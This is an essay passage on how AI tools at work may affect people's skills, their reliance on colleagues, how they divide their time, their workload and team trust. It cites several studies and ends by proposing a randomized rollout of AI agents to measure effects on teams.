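None of these studies makes clear how AI affects people's skills. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains grew as developers used AI more, perhaps because they were learning to work with it. But the models also improved over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Even if the developers got better at directing AI, they may not have become better programmers. Similarly, a commercial manager in the Procter & Gamble experiment who submitted a sound technical proposal with AI may be no better at judging one without it.

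A person who can get expertise from AI also has less reason to ask a colleague for it. Suppose a commercial manager used to take her questions about packaging to an engineer. The AI now answers most of them, and her proposals are as good as before. But the engineer no longer hears from her what customers complain about, and when the AI gives her a bad answer, she no longer knows whom to ask. This loss could not show up in a one-day workshop between people who mostly did not know each other, because it would appear only after colleagues had gone months without talking.

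Some evidence suggests that AI changes how people divide their time. MIT Sloan's *Productivity* mentions a study in which software developers with a generative AI tool did more coding and less project management. A manager would welcome this change if the developers were doing less tedious administration, but should worry if they were spending less time keeping track of what others were doing.

An eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 workers suggests a different strain on colleagues. According to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026), AI made employees more productive but did not reduce their workload. The researchers warned that employers might come to expect the higher output all the time, which could lead to pressure and burnout. Workers under that pressure may also have less time to help each other, though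 any technology that lets an employer raise its targets could have the same effect.

There is even less evidence on trust. The Nintendo experiment measured it over a few rounds, with a machine that did not talk. To learn what happens in a standing team, a company could give AI agents to some randomly chosen teams several months before the others. Along with each person's output, it would need to record how often people asked each other for help, who answered, and how well they managed on days when the AI was unavailable, because output alone would miss most of what makes them a team.
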